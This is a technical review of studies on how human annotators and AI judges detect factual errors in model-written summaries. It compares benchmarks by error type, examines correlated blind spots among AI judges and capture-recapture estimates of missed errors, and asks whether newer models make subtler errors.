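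The checkers saw faulty and accurate summaries side by side, so their kappas show only that people can recognise every type of error when they have both versions. They disagreed most about ordering errors.

The models found event and number errors most easily, while errors of order and cause tended to be the hardest, and two small models found none of these. The researchers list entity errors in neither group. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on event errors, with a recall of 78.7 percent. Event errors include wrong verbs, so predicate errors were not especially hard to catch.

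GPT-5.2-chat's percentages are consistent with it finding 53 of 64 number errors and 29 of 80 order errors. Each percentage has a margin of error of about ten points at these sample sizes, so chance can't explain the gap of about 47 points between them. Stronger models have come out since and may well find more errors of both types.

These figures count a hit only when the model described the error listed in the answer key. If flagging a faulty summary for any reason counts, GPT-5.2-chat caught 230 of 300, or 77 percent. It could reject most faulty summaries while missing most ordering errors because many summaries contained more than one type of error.

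The instructions may partly explain the low recall for causal errors. Models scored each summary from 0 to 5, and 3 or more counted as a pass. The instructions suggested a 3 for summaries that simplified a cause, and told models to accept any cause that the source supported, however indirect. A model might therefore notice a doubtful causal claim and still pass the summary. The instructions made no similar allowance for events in the wrong order.

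The answer key may also be incomplete, because other AI models identified the natural errors and people checked only about a third of the test set. If AI models tend to overlook errors of order, the key will omit some of them, and the true recall will be lower than reported.

Even the types of error that are easiest to catch include some hard cases. In one Chinese novel, an emperor leads 40,000 troops against a rebellion, while another 70,000 go to a different war. The Chinese model DeepSeek-v4 gave full marks to a summary in which he sent 70,000 against the rebellion. The wrong figure appears in the source, as it does with the altered drug seizure in BUMP.

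### Naming an error with both versions in view

Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) also found in *Halluverse-M3* that models handle wrong names better than more complex errors. They had an AI model insert one error into each of a set of correct answers and dialogue summaries in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. An entity error replaces a name. A relation error keeps the names but changes how they are connected, for example by giving a false cause, a wrong order or the wrong source for a statement. A sentence-level error adds unsupported information.

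GPT-4o had the highest accuracy in every language:

| Text | Entity | Relation | Sentence-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| English answers | 96% | 87% | 74% |
| English summaries | 90% | 79% | 68% |
| Hindi answers | 90% | 79% | 67% |
| Hindi summaries | 82% | 71% | 60% |

The researchers tested 14 models in four languages on two kinds of text. In all 112 combinations, accuracy was highest for entity errors and lowest for sentence-level errors. GPT-4o had also inserted the errors, which may have helped it detect them, but the order was the same for the other models.

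However, the models saw the original and altered text together and only had to name the type of error, not find it. A reviewer with only the altered text might easily notice an invented sentence but struggle to classify it, or the reverse. Abdaljalil and colleagues therefore provide good evidence of how well models classify errors, but very little of how well they detect them.

An earlier experiment shows how much these two skills can differ. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) gave models summaries that each contained one of five kinds of artificial error, and told them to flag only one kind. When asked to flag wrong pronouns, GPT-4 found 96 percent of them, but only 20 percent of its flags were correct. Each kind made up a fifth of the errors, so GPT-4 would have had the same precision by flagging every faulty summary.

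The relation category in *Halluverse-M3* is also too broad to show whether errors of order and cause are harder to detect than other errors. It is formally defined as any change to a statement's verb, date, quantity or polarity that leaves the names the same, so a negation and a false cause can both count as relation errors. A role swap would count as an entity error, because it puts a different name in each role.

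### A benchmark where wrong names rank low

Laban and colleagues also built SummEdits, a benchmark in which changed names were among the errors models caught least often. They first checked that a summary was sound, then had ChatGPT make many small edits to it. An annotator who had read the source decided which edits introduced an error. The benchmark has 6,348 edited summaries from ten fields, including news, US bills, Shakespeare and sales calls. Of these summaries, 63 percent contain an error.

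The models received only the source and the edited summary. The table gives their balanced accuracy for each type of error. The averages include three specialised detectors and ten language models.

| Type of error | Share of faulty summaries | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Average of 13 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed entity or phrase | 78% | 82.2% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 48% | 81.3% | 70.6% | 62.9% |
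| Invented fact | 22% | 87.0% | 74.2% | 64.1% |
| Added negation | 18% | 92.7% | 79.7% | 69.7% |

Balanced accuracy understates the differences between error types, because it averages the share of distorted summaries caught with the share of sound summaries passed. The second share should be the same for every type if the researchers used the same sound summaries throughout. In that case, since GPT-4's balanced accuracy was 10.5 points higher for negations than for changed entities, it caught a share of negations 21 percentage points higher.

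Human annotators scored 90.9 percent overall and GPT-4 scored 82.4 percent, but the annotators had already checked the original summary and could see what ChatGPT had changed. When GPT-4 also received the original, it scored 88.9 percent. GPT-4 was therefore nearly as good as people at judging a known change, and most of its difficulty was in finding the change without help. The study does not report human scores for each type of error.

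### Why the rankings differ

SummEdits has no category for errors of order or cause, so its results cannot conflict with those of *LongNovel* on either. The two also use the word "entity" differently. In SummEdits, an entity error can be any changed phrase that alters the meaning. SummEdits gives an example from Shakespeare's *Coriolanus*, in which a general warns that an alliance with the Volscians will endanger Rome. The altered summary says that an alliance with the Romans will endanger the Volscians. The two names have switched places, much as in a role swap. A low score for this category could therefore reflect trouble with swaps and subtle rewording rather than with wrong names.

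The number of errors in a summary also affects the scores. Many faulty summaries in SummEdits contain several types of error, and a model gets credit for flagging the summary whichever error it notices. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 81.0 percent for summaries with one type of error to 83.0 for two, 92.0 for three and 94.3 for four. Its 92.7 percent score on summaries with a negation might therefore be partly due to negations usually appearing alongside other errors. This could explain negation's whole lead over other error types only if most of those summaries contained at least three types, so it seems more likely that negations were also easier to detect.

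A reviewer can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Laban and colleagues had annotators read more than 3,600 explanations that models gave for calling a summary faulty. Only three of the 16 models explained the error correctly more than half the time. GPT-3.5 gave more accurate verdicts than an early version of Claude but produced almost half as many correct explanations. In *LongNovel*'s figures for each error type, a detection counts only if the reviewer gives the right reason. SummEdits counts verdicts alone, so we can't tell how its four error types would rank under the stricter rule.

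A wrong name may also be harder to catch when it resembles the right one, as in the Moses illusion. One altered summary of *Sense and Sensibility* in *LongNovel* has Elinor fall in love with Robert Ferrars instead of his brother Edward. Robert is also in the novel and shares Edward's surname, so he is a much closer match than an unrelated name would be. None of these benchmarks measures how close a substitute is to the original, so one could contain mostly near matches and another mostly obvious mistakes without anyone knowing.

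The sources in *LongNovel* are much longer than those in SummEdits, where a Shakespeare scene is about 700 words long. A longer source gives a reviewer more text to check and puts related events further apart. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared six detectors on chatbot answers based on supplied documents. All six did worse when the documents exceeded 5,000 characters. An AI judge's F1 score fell from 0.71 on documents under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on the longer ones, and a specially trained detector's fell from 0.73 to 0.50.

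But length doesn't have the same effect everywhere. GPT-5.2-chat flagged 77 percent of the faulty summaries in *LongNovel* when the passages had about 16,000 tokens, and 78 percent when they had about 100,000. Length may still make errors of order harder to find, since a reviewer has to connect two distant passages, but the published figures don't break down recall by both error type and length.

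The models' task probably explains why they misnamed so many sentence-level errors in *Halluverse-M3*, where the texts are too short for length to be the cause. An invented fact matches nothing in the source, which could make it fairly easy to detect in SummEdits. But to name the error in *Halluverse-M3*, a model must decide whether it is a new claim or an altered version of one in the source. Human annotators had the same difficulty, confusing wrong predicates with out-of-article errors.

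### Detectors built around names and numbers

Some older detectors missed certain errors because of their design. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, invited other teams to find the errors in computer-written basketball reports like those in their earlier study. Three annotators had already marked 622 errors in the 30 test reports. The table shows the recall of the three best automatic systems and of a person who worked from the suggestions of Laval University's software.

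| Type of error | Charles and Pompeu Fabra universities | National Institute of Japanese Literature | Laval University, software alone | Laval University, person with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 75% | 36% | 59% | 92% |
| Number | 78% | 70% | 44% | 86% |
| Word | 51% | 35% | 36% | 68% |
| Context | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75% |

Context errors, such as implying that a player belongs to the wrong team, depend on the surrounding sentences. The software from Charles and Pompeu Fabra universities checked each sentence separately, so it could not have caught them. The human reviewer found most context errors, but only 40 percent of the passages the reviewer marked as context errors were in the answer key.

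All the automatic systems missed the same 84 errors. Thomson and Reiter sorted these by the kind of sentence that contained them:

| Kind of sentence | Errors | Example, or what a checker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statement | 27 | A player gets another player's statistics |
| Comparison of two teams | 26 | One team is "out-scoring" the other 28–28 |
| "Only other" claim | 14 | A player is the "only other" one to score ten or more |
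| Fact from outside the game | 11 | Averages over earlier games, or the schedule |
| Description of a group | 6 | A false statement about a pair of players |

To check an "only other" claim, a system has to find every player on the team who scored at least ten points and confirm that the report has already mentioned the rest. It can't just compare one name or number with the match statistics. Errors in ordinary numbers made up 33 percent of all errors but only 8 percent of those every system missed. Still, about a third of the missed errors were in simple statements, so complexity does not explain them all.

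Training data can limit a detector in a similar way. In the study that introduced the seven categories, Pagnoni and colleagues found that metrics trained on artificial swaps missed discourse errors. One widely used set of artificial errors changes dates, names, numbers, pronouns and negation, but includes no false causes or events in the wrong order. A detector can do very well on such a set and poorly on other tests. Laban and colleagues tested SummaC, a specialised detector, on 25 examples of each kind of error from this set, and it found every wrong date, name, number and negation. Its balanced accuracy on SummEdits was only 58.8 percent.

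Wrong pronouns were the hardest of the five kinds of error for the language models in that test, which caught 39 percent of them on average. In one example, a news summary referred to the television presenter Mary Berry as "he". GPT-4 caught 74 percent of wrong pronouns, compared with 84 percent of wrong numbers. Each kind had only 25 examples, so small differences between kinds are unreliable.

Other developers deliberately limit the kinds of error their detectors look for. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities* (2025) describes a method that targets invented names, dates and citations while a chatbot is still writing. Checking a few words at a time makes this possible. Such a detector is not designed to catch a report that gives real events in the wrong order, so a text that passes could still be inaccurate.

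### Are planted errors too easy?

Most of these benchmarks use planted errors, which could mislead researchers if they are easier or harder to detect than natural ones. Chen and colleagues argue that planted errors are easier to detect. They tested the same detectors on HaluEval, for which an AI model wrote false answers on request, and on three sets of answers with natural errors. Every detector had an F1 score above 0.8 on HaluEval and below 0.7 on each of the other sets.

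F1 is a poor basis for this comparison because it depends on how common errors are. Half of the HaluEval answers are faulty, compared with about 18 percent of the RAGTruth test answers. Where errors are rarer, the same false-alarm rate produces lower precision and therefore a lower F1. Balanced accuracy, which can be calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy, removes this effect. The table compares an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples from each set.

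| Test set | Errors | AI judge, F1 | AI judge, balanced accuracy | Fine-tuned detector, F1 | Fine-tuned detector, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Planted | 0.83 | 82% | 1.00 | 99.6% |
| RAGTruth | Natural | 0.62 | 83% | 0.67 | 81% |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 0.69 | 77% | 0.66 | 74% |
| Dolly | Natural | 0.65 | 69% | Not tested | Not tested |

The AI judge's balanced accuracy was about the same on the natural errors in RAGTruth as on the planted errors in HaluEval. It was lower on the other two sets, but they differ from HaluEval in more than the origin of their errors. TRIVIA+, for example, has far longer source documents. The evidence that planted errors are easier for an AI judge is therefore weak.

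The evidence is much stronger for the fine-tuned detector, which was almost perfect on HaluEval but reached only 74 to 81 percent on natural errors. It had probably learned to recognise the style a model uses when asked to write a false answer. When Chen and colleagues plotted the answers by similarity, the planted errors in HaluEval stood apart from the sound answers, while the natural errors in the other sets were mixed in with sound ones.

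Training results from *LongNovel* fit this explanation. On passages of about 16,000 tokens, the small model Qwen3-8B had a balanced accuracy of 57 percent before extra training. Training it on data with natural errors raised this to 58 percent, and adding data with planted errors raised it to 77 percent. Almost half of the faulty summaries at that length contain errors that AI models had planted in the same way. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning what planted errors look like, though the model trained on both kinds of data also had more examples.

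Natural errors can also seem harder to detect because their labels are less reliable. After training, individual TRIVIA+ annotators were about 77 percent accurate, so the researchers combined several judgments. Laban and colleagues looked at 101 summaries in the AggreFact benchmark that GPT-4 had flagged but that were labeled sound, which made them count as false alarms. In 80 of them, an annotator found that GPT-4 had correctly explained at least one real error.

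How researchers plant an error may matter more than the fact that they planted it. The small changes people made by hand for BUMP were harder for automatic metrics to detect than the errors in earlier collections of model-written summaries. Changing one figure leaves the rest of the text intact, which gives far fewer clues than a whole false answer written by a model.

### Removing the easy edits

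Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024), in *SummExecEdit*, tried to make planted errors harder to find. They had a model choose one short passage in a summary and replace only that, instead of rewriting the summary. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to remove any edit that only changed a date or number or replaced a word with its opposite, because they considered these edits trivial.

The earlier results don't entirely support this filter. Opposites were the hardest of the four error types in SummEdits for GPT-4, even though many of the summaries containing them also had other errors. Errors in dates and numbers are also among those that matter most in a medical note or a contract. A benchmark without these errors can still test whether a model notices subtle changes of meaning, but its overall score will not show how often the model would catch a wrong dose.

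The final set has 2,121 faulty summaries and 2,120 sound ones. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged about 74 percent of them correctly, and GPT-4 Turbo about 73 percent. On SummEdits, GPT-4 scored 81 percent even on summaries with only one type of error. The two versions of GPT-4 differ, but the lower score suggests that detection depends on how subtle an error is as well as how many errors a summary contains.

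Scores fell further when models also had to explain the error. Claude 3 Opus flagged 67 percent of the faulty summaries but scored only 49 percent when Thorat and colleagues also graded its explanations. Of 350 explanations that were wrong or only partly right, 45 percent attributed the error to an unrelated part of the summary. A person who relied on such an explanation could change an accurate sentence and leave the error in place.

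All 20-plus language models passed the same 60 faulty summaries. If each model had missed errors independently at its own rate, we would expect almost no summary to get past all of them, so the models must find some of the same errors difficult. Faulty labels could produce the same pattern, because for 6 to 8 percent of otherwise suitable edits in a pilot, at least one annotator judged that the edit was not an error. But the researchers reread the 60 summaries and found three main kinds of error: information that is not in the source, wrong inferences from information that is, and slight shifts in meaning. A false cause could count as a wrong inference, but the study does not give separate figures for errors about causes or the order of events.

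## Do human and AI reviewers miss the same errors?

A person and an AI judge can each overlook many errors and still work well together if they overlook different ones. In the medical study, the AI judge flagged hundreds of errors that no annotator had marked, and the annotators flagged more than a hundred that the judge had passed. On short stories, however, the errors that people tended to miss were also harder for language models.

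### An AI judge and annotators on the same answers

Cecil and Freedman showed their AI judge, GPT-5, the medical answers one section at a time. They told it that errors were fairly rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one. GPT-5 caught 71 percent of the errors according to the practitioners' verdicts and 80 percent according to the fact-checkers', with 90 percent precision in both cases. A single annotator had found only about 20 percent of the errors.

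The pool of 834 suspect sections shows how far the judge and the annotators overlapped:

| Who flagged the section | Sections |
|---|---|
| AI judge only | 389 |
| At least one annotator, but not the judge | 207 |
| The judge and at least one annotator | 203 |
| Nobody, though a chatbot had instructions to insert an error | 35 |

Practitioners upheld about 530 of the judge's 592 flags. Only the judge had raised 389 of the 592, and even if all the rejected flags were among these, about 327 of them marked real errors. Practitioners also found errors in about 173 of the 242 sections that the judge had passed. The annotators had missed at most 35 of those too, so people caught at least 138 errors that the judge missed.

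The judge's recall of 71 percent is probably too high, because the judge helped to choose the sections that adjudicators reviewed. A harder test is how many of the annotators' finds it also made. From the counts above, it caught between 45 and 60 percent of the real errors in the pool that annotators had flagged. (The pool leaves out errors that the judge and every annotator agreed on, which would raise this range slightly.)

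Cecil and Freedman also ran the same judge nine more times, but did not send its new flags to adjudicators. Its median recall was 67 percent measured against the practitioners' verdicts and 74 percent against the fact-checkers'. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, given the same instructions, reached 59 and 65 percent, respectively. Both models still found far more errors than a single annotator.

### How the same judge scored 2 percent

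Researchers often build an answer key from the labels on which all their annotators agree. In the medical study, that key would cover 1,339 sections, only six of them faulty. The judge flagged five of those six, but its precision was 2 percent, so it must have flagged between 200 and 330 sections in all. The annotators had unanimously passed nearly all of them.

The answer key counts each of those flags as a false alarm, but practitioners who reviewed the flags that only the judge raised upheld most of them. A researcher who had only the annotators' labels would conclude that the judge was useless, even though the labels were the main problem.

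The audit of the AggreFact benchmark by Laban and colleagues suggests the same. GPT-4 was at least partly right about 80 of the 101 summaries where it had flagged an error and the benchmark's label had not, so at least 6 percent of the benchmark's labels were wrong. But the audit covered only summaries that GPT-4 had flagged, so it could not reveal errors that both GPT-4 and the original annotators had missed.

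### Errors that are hard for people and models

In the short-story study by Subbiah and colleagues, the three annotators in the third group worked from GPT-4's lists of possible errors. They explained why they agreed or disagreed with each item, then judged each summary as a whole.

The original annotators had judged 35 summaries faulty. In 21 of these, one of the three annotators had missed the error, and the researchers called those cases hard. The AI-assisted group flagged 76 percent of the hard cases, while the researchers flagged 52 percent. But the assisted group also flagged 36 of the 61 summaries that the original annotators had passed, compared with 19 for the researchers. Against the original labels, the assisted group's balanced accuracy was 62 percent and the researchers' was 69 percent.

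Many of the extra flags were correct. Of the 60 summaries that the researchers eventually accepted as faulty, the assisted group found 50, the researchers 43 and the original annotators 35. The assisted group also wrongly flagged 15 of the 36 sound summaries. The researchers have no false alarms only because this comparison counted every error they found as real.

Some of the false alarms arose when annotators accepted GPT-4's mistaken objections. One story's narrator, Hope, explains that a woman cursed her father "with me as the vessel". GPT-4 flagged a summary for calling Hope a victim of the curse, and annotators agreed because the curse was aimed at the father, although Hope plainly suffers under it too.

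The researchers also had models judge the summaries without people. The table separates errors that all three human groups caught from errors that at least one group missed.

| AI reviewer | Caught by all human groups (20 summaries) | Missed by at least one group (40 summaries) | Sound summaries wrongly flagged (36 summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, judging the whole summary | 55% | 25% | 19% |
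| GPT-4, judging one claim at a time | 70% | 53% | 28% |
| Claude 3, judging the whole summary | 20% | 3% | 0% |
| MiniCheck, a smaller trained detector | 80% | 80% | 86% |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 both did worse on the errors that some of the people had missed than on those that everybody caught. MiniCheck did equally well on both sets, but only by flagging nearly everything. The comparison has two weaknesses. One of the human groups had help from GPT-4, so the errors that everybody caught may partly be ones that are easy for GPT-4 to detect. A summary with several errors is also easier for any reviewer to reject, whatever kinds of error it contains.

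### How often both reviewers miss an error

If two reviewers miss errors independently, the chance that both miss a given error is the product of their miss rates. If one misses 10 percent of errors and the other misses 5 percent, both miss 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 of them, or one in 200.

Shared blind spots raise that figure. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship. With miss rates m₁ and m₂, and a correlation ρ between the two reviewers' misses,

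joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the joint miss rate if the reviewers miss errors independently, and the second is the increase due to correlation between their misses. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 raises the joint miss rate from 0.5 percent to about 2.5 percent. The highest possible rate is 5 percent, which occurs when the weaker reviewer misses every error that the better one misses. The joint miss rate can therefore vary tenfold even when each reviewer's individual miss rate is fixed.

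The individual miss rates also set a lower limit on the share of errors that both reviewers miss. Suppose an annotator misses 80 percent of errors and an AI judge misses 25 percent. At least 5 percent of errors must get past both, because the two rates add up to 105 percent. If their misses are independent, 20 percent get past both, so the annotator catches only a fifth of the errors that the judge misses.

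### Estimating the errors that nobody found

The overlap between two searches suggested that about 63 of the short-story summaries were faulty. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals, and it can also estimate how many errors neither reviewer found. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 real errors, another finds 120, and 30 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 75 percent of the first reviewer's errors. If the 120 are also 75 percent of all the errors, then

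total ≈ (40 × 120) / 30 = 160

The two lists together contain 40 + 120 − 30 = 130 different errors, so both reviewers missed about 30.

This estimate works only if the reviewers' finds are independent. Suppose the text also contains 50 false causal links that neither reviewer would notice. The lists would still have 40, 120 and 30 entries, so the estimate would still be 160, but the true total would be 210 and both reviewers would have missed 80 errors.

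A less extreme blind spot has a similar effect. If there are 200 errors, independent reviewers with these recalls would have about 24 finds in common. If both tend to notice the same obvious errors, they might have 30 in common, and the larger overlap lowers the estimated total. If the reviewers instead divide the work, for example with one checking names and the other checking causes, they will have few finds in common and the estimate will be too high.

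If all the annotators in the medical study are treated as one reviewer, the method suggests that neither the annotators nor the judge caught roughly 200 to 500 faulty sections. The range is wide because the published counts do not show exactly which flags practitioners upheld. Even 200 would be a substantial addition to the about 700 faulty sections that practitioners confirmed. The number is higher if the annotators and the judge tend to miss the same errors.

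### Why more AI judges add less than expected

Different AI models often make the same mistakes, so adding a judge from another company may not catch what the first one missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

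A reviewer that shares a writer's mistaken belief will approve the mistake. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, and this method overrated the models that were less accurate than the grader.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a related bias. AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Their similarity measure corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, but calculates it from the models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 percent of a more accurate Llama model's. They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

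Later studies measured what this does to a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to checking a summary against its source. The correct answer for each of 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

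effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas we would expect less than one such case if the judges were independent. The judges gave a unanimous verdict on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. *LongNovel* similarly found that voting among models gave no significant gain over the best one.

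Kohli estimates that ten people's labels contain four to six effective votes, roughly twice as many as the nine judges'. The comparison favours people somewhat, because their majority defines the correct answer. It also treats people as interchangeable, which hides any bias one person shows from item to item.

Correlations between pairs of reviewers do not reveal how often a whole panel fails. Consider three reviewers, A, B and C, who check a text with four errors:

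| | Panel 1: who misses it | Panel 2: who misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Error 1 | Nobody | A, B and C |
| Error 2 | B and C | A |
| Error 3 | A and C | B |
| Error 4 | A and B | C |

In both panels, each reviewer misses two errors and each pair of reviewers shares exactly one miss, so all the pairwise correlations are identical. But the reviewers in the first panel together catch every error, while one error in four gets past every reviewer in the second.

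In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, whereas a statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted about 2 percent. A vote can't choose a correct answer that no member gave, so this rate limits the accuracy of any panel of those models. The models were solving problems, not reviewing texts, and 17 failures is a small number, but the limit also applies to reviewers, because combining verdicts can't reveal an error that every judge missed.

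Using models from different companies may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge the same true and false statements. They tested both the models' written answers and probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Mixing families affects only the correlation between errors, and a less accurate partner can cancel the gain.

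The same study detects some shared errors without an answer key. It gives models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If two models both accept both statements, both have accepted the false one. The rate at which this happens is a guaranteed minimum for the joint miss rate and does not assume that the models err independently. It can be far below the true rate, however, because it does not count cases where both models accept only the false statement.

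### Overlap by type of error

None of these studies measures how often people and AI judges miss the same errors of a given type. Kohli separates results by the correct answer and finds the strongest correlation for contradictions, but does not report whether the contradictions involved names, causes or dates.

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to answering this question. People and models marked errors in computer-written weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports, using six categories such as "contradictory" and "misleading". Models also marked propaganda techniques in news articles. In a sample from both tasks, the model marks that the researchers judged correct overlapped with human marks by only 51 percent, or 24 percent if the category also had to match. Some of the mismatch comes from people marking the wrong passages, since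 only 45 percent of a sample of the human marks on the computer-written texts were correct. People and models may also notice different things. The study compares the categories that people and models chose, but does not count the errors that both overlooked.

In the medical data, adjudicators sorted reviewers' comments by subject. Medical information, such as symptoms or treatments, was the subject of 48 percent of the AI judge's comments, compared with 21 to 40 percent for the three groups of annotators. Citations came up in 16 percent of the judge's comments and 21 to 29 percent of the annotators', even though the annotators did not have to check them. Cecil and Freedman's re-examination of the MedExpert answers covered 32 confirmed errors that only the experts had marked and 51 that only the judge had marked. Comments about clarity were involved in 62 percent of the former and 31 percent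 of the latter. People and the judge may therefore have different strengths, but "medical information" is a broad category that could include both a wrong drug name and a false cause.

Lists of errors that every machine missed also don't establish whether human and AI reviewers miss the same errors. Thomson and Reiter sorted 84 such errors in basketball reports by sentence type, but people had compiled the answer key, so it omits any errors that people also missed.

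Two reviewers can miss many of the same errors even if their misses are independent within each type of error, because both may find some types harder to catch. In an invented example, a text has 100 wrong numbers and 100 events in the wrong order, and each reviewer misses 10 percent of the wrong numbers and 60 percent of the ordering errors. On average, both will miss the same 1 wrong number and 36 ordering errors, a total of 37.

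Across all types, each reviewer found 130 errors, and 97 of these were the same. Capture-recapture on these combined counts would estimate about 174 errors in total, including 11 that both reviewers missed. Estimating each type separately gives the correct total of 200 and shows that nearly all the missed errors are errors of order.

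## Do more capable models leave errors that are harder to catch?

If reviewers miss some kinds of error much more often than others, the number of errors they miss depends partly on which kinds the writer tends to make. Several studies have found that newer AI models make fewer plain mistakes with names, numbers and verbs, so subtler errors make up a larger share of those that remain.

The share of hard errors can rise even as their number falls. Suppose an old model makes 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones in a set of texts, and a new model makes 10 easy errors and 15 hard ones. The share of hard errors has tripled, from 20 to 60 percent. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of easy errors and 30 percent of hard ones would catch 78 percent of the old model's errors but only 54 percent of the new model's. They would still miss fewer errors with the new model, about 12 instead of 22.

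### News summaries from 2015 to 2020

Pagnoni and colleagues published error rates for each model that wrote their news summaries. Five of these models summarised the same 250 articles. The last two columns of the table come from multiplying the share of summaries that were faulty by the share of faulty summaries that had each error.

| Model | Faulty summaries | Faulty summaries with a coreference error | Coreference errors: summaries affected per 100 | Entity errors: summaries affected per 100 |
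|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq (2015) | 74.8% | 15% | 11 | 34 |
| Pointer-generator (2017) | 26.5% | 39% | 10 | 12 |
| Bottom-Up (2018) | 62.6% | 17% | 11 | 35 |
| BERTSum (2019) | 27.2% | 23% | 6 | 10 |
| BART (2020) | 23.8% | 33% | 8 | 6 |

Coreference errors, such as the unclear pronouns that annotators often overlooked, appeared in 33 percent of BART's faulty summaries and 15 percent of Seq2Seq's. BART made slightly fewer coreference errors in total, but its share was higher because it made more than 80 percent fewer entity errors than Seq2Seq.

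The pointer-generator model had an even higher share of coreference errors than BART, even though it was older. It copied large parts of the article, often whole sentences. Copying avoids many wrong names, but a copied sentence can include "he" or "they" without the earlier sentence that showed who was meant. How a model writes can therefore change its mix of errors as much as its ability does.

Some automatic detectors also did worse on the errors of BERTSum and BART, two summarisers first trained on large amounts of general text. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that the artificial errors used to train some detectors resembled the mistakes of older models. The pattern was less clear in their other news collection, which has single-sentence summaries.

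### Fewer wrong numbers, more misleading sentences

The basketball reports are a clearer case of a subtle error becoming more common. Thomson and Reiter counted the errors in 20 reports from each of three systems. The 2020 system read the match statistics with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, while the other two used an older type.

| System | Number errors per report | Context errors per report | All errors per report | Estimated misses per report | Estimated share missed |
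|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10.4 | 0.3 | 24.3 | 8.4 | 34% |
| 2019 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 19.3 | 6.6 | 34% |
| 2020 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 17.5 | 7.1 | 41% |

The newest system made about half as many number errors as the oldest, but more than five times as many context errors. Nearly all of these context errors were true but misleading statements about players.

The estimates of missed errors assume that the best automatic checker would catch each type of error at the same rate as in the contest, where it caught no context errors. On that assumption, it would miss a larger share of the 2020 system's errors than of the 2017 system's, but fewer errors in total. It would miss slightly more errors in total from the 2020 system than from the 2019 system, but with only 20 reports per system, this difference could be due to chance.

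Thomson and Reiter do not know why the newest system made more context errors. They suggest that learning to match players with their statistics better may have made it worse at putting the players in a sensible order. If so, the increase came from one system's design and need not recur in other capable models.

### Easy and hard errors in story summaries

Subbiah and colleagues also counted each model's easy errors, which all three annotators flagged, and its hard errors, which one annotator missed. The older and newer models summarised different stories, and those given to the newer models were longer.

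| Model | Summaries | Average story length | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci-3 | 11 | 610 words | 1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | 11 | 610 words | 4 | 1 |
| Claude 2 | 11 | 610 words | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 21 | 849 words | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-4 | 21 | 849 words | 2 | 7 |
| Claude 3 | 21 | 849 words | 0 | 2 |

Of the older models' 15 faulty summaries, 6 were hard to catch, compared with 15 of the newer models' 20. Subbiah and colleagues take this as a sign that errors will keep getting harder to detect. But a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time if there were no real difference between the groups. The two groups also summarized different stories, which could account for some of the gap.

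Comparing models on the same stories gives less support to the prediction. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had almost the same results. Claude 3 left no easy errors, but it had only two faulty summaries, so this could be chance. If its errors had the same ratio of easy to hard as the GPT models' errors, both summaries would be hard about half the time. The difference in the number of faulty summaries is more striking, since each GPT model had nine.

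Even that comparison is uncertain, because these counts rely on labels from the original annotators, who missed 25 of the 60 faulty summaries. If Claude 3's errors were especially subtle, the annotators would have missed more of them, and the model would look more accurate than it was.

### Plausible inferences that nobody stated

A newer kind of error is harder to distinguish from the inferences a good reader makes. For *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) had two linguists check summaries of everyday conversations by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a smaller language model. In one conversation, Greg has to work late and asks Betsy to pick up Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", which is probably true, but neither Greg nor Betsy says so.

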